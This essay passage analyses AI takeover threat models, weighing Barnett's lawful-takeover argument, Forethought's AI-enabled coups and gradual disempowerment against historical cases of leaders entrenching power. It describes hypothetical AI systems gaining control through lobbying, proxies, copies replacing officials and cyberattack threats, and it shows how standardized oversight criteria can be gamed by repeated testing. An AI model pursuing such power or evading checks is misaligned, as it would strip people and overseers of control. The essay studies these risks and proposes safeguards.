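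Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, argues that an AI takeover may not be worthwhile even when it is easy. If control is worth 100 and seizing it would use up only 5 of that, a system that can get 96 through trade is better off trading. He therefore expects AI systems with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and buy property. People could live on savings, investments and welfare, with the law protecting what they own. He points out that people already live among billions of others who don't fully share their values, and that violent takeovers are much rarer than the classic argument would predict.

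Barnett also thinks that a lawful takeover would not be very bad in itself. He asks why anyone should object to robots earning most of the world's wealth if they had the same feelings and behaviour as humans. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three things AI systems might do: dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them by taking away their means of building a good life, or disenfranchise humanity by deciding how civilization develops. In Barnett's future, people might be rich and safe but still disenfranchised.

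The replies to Barnett mostly concern the word "lawful". One commenter imagined AI systems that lobby politicians to legalize heat pollution and then build so many factories on the sea floor that the oceans boil. Another imagined them buying up farmland until many people could not feed themselves. The AIs could do both without breaking a law, but their victims would not have agreed to it, so something "lawful and peaceful" need not be voluntary. Barnett answered that he would call boiling the oceans violent and unlawful. The commenter replied that people don't usually call a coal company's pollution violent, although it causes floods.

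The record of human leaders gives some support to Barnett's comparison of costs. Álvaro Uribe and Macky Sall obeyed their courts when leaving office was bearable, while rulers who had already used violence had more to lose by leaving. The record gives much less support to his reliance on legal protection. Viktor Orbán's party lawfully rewrote the rules that were supposed to limit it, and Hugo Chávez's allies changed the rules for removing judges. If AI systems owned most of the wealth and could lobby, they could change the laws protecting human property.

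The lawful route also takes patience. A system that cares only about finishing this week's task gains nothing from influence it would acquire in ten years. Carlsmith finds the case for expecting AI to care about outcomes that far ahead weaker than the case for expecting AI that can plan.

### Hitler and Putin as precedents

In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, Eisenpress (2024) cites Hitler and Putin as evidence that a takeover can be gradual. He writes that both first gained power through democratic processes and then removed checks and balances step by step, and that nothing is stopping AI from taking a similar path.

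Hitler is a poor example of gaining power gradually, because he took every lawmaking power within two months, while many of his opponents were under arrest. Putin is a better example, since he kept up a constitutional pretence for more than a decade. But Putin had already run the domestic security service, and Boris Yeltsin made him acting president before any voter had chosen him. Both Hitler and Putin controlled police and prosecutors from early on, and no AI system starts with that control.

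Other writers add Orbán and Erdoğan to the list and claim that all four hollowed out elections without deploying military force. This is roughly true if it means that soldiers did not carry out the takeovers, but it leaves out the Nazi paramilitaries, the mass arrests in Turkey and the jailing of Putin's rivals. Orbán needed the least force of the four and is the only one who was voted out.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could help human proxies take over a country, and cites Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte as proof that humans have done it. Lenin and Bonaparte both came to power in armed coups, so they are not evidence for a lawful route. The essay rejects the objection that other people constrained these dictators, because dictators could still order their subjects to build weapons. This doesn't answer the objection, because a ruler strong enough to build a bomb can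 still depend on generals who might remove him. An AI working through a proxy would have a similar problem, since the proxy could turn against it once in office, as Lenín Moreno turned against Rafael Correa in Ecuador.

### A leader who no longer needs officials

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has a stronger historical basis because it is mainly about people who already hold power. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as political strategy and cyber offence. Much of it concerns coups with autonomous weapons, but it also covers democratic backsliding.

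Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader watch far more people and enforce neglected rules against his opponents. AI could also help him find loopholes in the constitution and win elections by large margins. If he replaced officials, even those in the election commission, with AI systems that obey him, no official would be left in those posts to refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

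The table compares what leaders in the record relied on with what these writers expect AI to supply.

| Resource | Human leaders so far | A leader with advanced AI | An AI system acting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Won or received it lawfully | Already holds it | None; might gain legal rights or manage companies |
| Party | Supplied votes in parliament | Still needed at first; AI advises on strategy | None; might recruit human allies |
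| Voters | Had to win several elections | Still needed at first; AI improves persuasion | None; might influence them or back a proxy |
| Obedient officials | Had to be rewarded, persuaded or frightened | AI replaces them | Copies of itself could do the work |
| Force | Police and soldiers, who could refuse | Autonomous weapons, if the military adopts them | None at first; might threaten cyberattacks |

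In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson calls Venezuela the best case study of this process from start to finish and Hungary perhaps the best recent example. Orbán lost Hungary's election the following April, and Venezuela's government turned to deadly repression in 2017, so neither case shows that law alone can keep a leader in power. But this barely weakens Davidson's main point that leaders depend on human helpers and have to give them reasons to go along, a dependence that AI could end.

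Automation would remove some of the resistance that helped defeat past attempts. Israeli reservists would have had no leverage over an air force that needed no pilots, and AI systems built to be loyal would not have leaked the recordings in North Macedonia. Gruevski's coalition partner and Moreno, however, drew their leverage from parliamentary votes or public office. Automation would therefore weaken resistance by staff well before it weakened resistance by politicians.

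Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal plan needs the help of 50 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 36 percent. If 50 copies of one AI system do the same work and all respond alike, with the same 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays hidden rises to 98 percent.

The same uniformity could protect a democracy, because copies of a system trained to refuse illegal orders would all refuse at once, while officials have to guess whether their colleagues will. Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems to follow the law and having independent auditors check them for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

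Requiring AI to follow the law would have limited effect on executive aggrandizement, however, because much of it is legal. A law-following AI civil servant might have refused to withhold court rulings from Poland's official journal, but it would have had no reason to refuse to apply Orbán's cardinal laws or a statute that a captured court had upheld. In Poland today, it would also have to decide which of two leaderships speaks for the Constitutional Tribunal. Forethought concedes that it is unclear what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and that some dangerous acts may need separate prohibitions because no law forbids them.

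Another doubt is who would run the safeguards. One reader of the report suggested that a cynical leader would guard against an AI-enabled coup by putting his own allies in charge of the AI companies. A similar fear of the other side leads some voters to tolerate violations. The leader's advantage may be small if courts, newspapers and opposition parties have AI as good as his, because they can use it to look for his loopholes and challenge them.

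### Rules that a later government can exploit

Automation can help an aggrandizing leader even if an earlier government introduced it in good faith. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that adopts AI to make administrative decisions and then loses office to a successor who may want to dismantle democracy.

Language models' outputs are uncertain, so officials can't defend them in court as they stand. The government therefore adds a layer of fixed criteria, records and thresholds that passes some decisions and flags others for review. This makes open lawbreaking easier to detect, but it also lets the successor draft an order, see whether it passes, change the wording and try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful order that passes and stays in force, 20 attempts give him an 18 percent chance of at least one success, and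 200 attempts give him an 87 percent chance.

In Peterson's model, an autocratic successor can prevail by openly breaking the rules or by obeying the letter of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two risks combine as the criteria become more standardized.

| Standardization | Succeeds by open abuse | Succeeds within the rules | Succeeds either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 40% |
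| Moderate | 15% | 14% | 27% |
| Full | 10% | 26% | 33% |

The first reforms make the country safer because they deter blatant abuse. Later reforms deter little more, but they keep making the system more predictable for insiders, so the total risk rises again. Peterson recommends limiting how many versions of a decision an official can test, separating the people who test decisions from those who carry them out, and reversing abuses quickly. He does not recommend keeping fewer records, because in his model records help only the overseers.

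A later democratic government may repair only part of the damage, because public services will by then depend on the system and rebuilding it would cost more than the government expects to gain from the remaining repairs. Poland's coalition faced a similar problem with the disputed judges.

One objection is that clearer rules leave less room for abuse. Peterson accepts that the danger he describes can disappear if standardization removes ambiguity fast enough. The model isn't based on data, so it can't show which case applies to real governments. Turkey provides an example of the mechanism without AI, where the election board used a rule about who could chair polling stations to annul Istanbul's mayoral election.

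### Losing influence without a plan

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As co-author David Duvenaud said in an interview with Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems ran the police and drafted the laws, governments could neglect citizens with few consequences. Elections might continue, but less would depend on them.

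Gradual AI influence has no leader whom voters could remove. Each company or ministry adopts AI because its rivals do, and those that hold back fall behind. Hungarians could end Orbán's rule by electing Péter Magyar, but electing a different party would change much less if every party had to govern through the same AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with states that live off oil and answer less to their citizens. Venezuela partly fits this pattern, since Chávez could fire striking oil workers and still pay for popular social programmes once oil prices rose. In Israel, by contrast, a general strike helped stop the judicial overhaul within a day. Norway has large oil revenues but is still a firm democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a new source of income. The comparison with AI is limited, since Norway still needs its people to work.

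Critics of the hypothesis have suggested that everyone could own shares in the AI economy, or that states could tax AI and pay their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the tax proposal, arguing that citizens who live on state payments depend on the government more than it depends on them, so redistribution solves the economic problem but leaves citizens with even less political power.

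Another critic expects people to ask AI advisers whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and to reject it if so. The reply was that leaders who reject such arrangements would probably lose power to leaders who accept them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its point that ideas that stopped people from being productive used to hold back the societies that adopted them, a limit on culture that would vanish if AI did the work. A later commentator asks whether a society that already struggles to agree on facts would notice the problem in time. People also disagree about whether the problem is new, because companies turned money into political influence long before AI.

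I find no case in the record that tests the hypothesis directly, because every ruler in it still needed people.

### Why the success rate doesn't carry over

About one in six of the concluded attempts on Laebens's list ended in a lasting takeover. Every leader on the list had already won control of a government, so the figure measures how often such leaders went on to entrench themselves. It is a poor starting estimate for AI because it doesn't measure how often an outsider without citizenship, a party or a legal right to hold office wins control in the first place.

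The reasons leaders failed don't fully apply to AI either. Term limits stopped several leaders, but an AI system has no term and doesn't grow old. Unlike a president, though, it can be switched off. An AI might also learn from many failed attempts in simulation, or a single early failure might lead governments to restrict every copy. Some of these differences would make an AI harder to stop than a leader and others would make it easier, and no one knows how large they are.

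A successful incumbent takeover keeps one person or party in power in one country, whereas disenfranchisement in Bales's sense affects all of humanity. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is still speculative.

The historical rate is based on human leaders, so it is at least relevant to a human leader who uses AI. But those leaders governed when officials could refuse orders and allies could defect, and Forethought argues that AI would change both conditions.

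### Precautions that still make sense

Some lessons apply whether the actor is a person or a machine. The most general is to look for a loss of control early, while the means of reversing it still work. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, how complex legislation becomes, and how far courts and security services rely on AI. The dispute over V-Dem's ratings suggests tracking countable facts where possible. Laebens's definition of aggrandizement suggests watching for AI influence combined with weak outside checks. For example, AI that drafts a ministry's rules is less worrying if people outside the ministry can still overturn them.

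Judges who can still rule against the government matter for the same reason, as Uribe and Sall found when judges ruled against them. If a court relied on the same AI system as the ministry it was reviewing, the two might share errors or hidden loyalties, and the court would be only formally independent. Forethought's advice to use several suppliers for military AI systems would make sense for courts too.

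Delegation should also be reversible, and an expiry date isn't enough to ensure that. The Enabling Act had one, but a Reichstag made up of Hitler's supporters extended it. A body that doesn't benefit from the arrangement should therefore have to approve any renewal. People must also still be able to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI is about to replace, so a government could keep the legal right to take a task back but have nobody left who knows how to do it. Keeping trained staff in reserve costs money every year, and competition will push governments to cut that spending. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and think they will hold only if countries agree on them.
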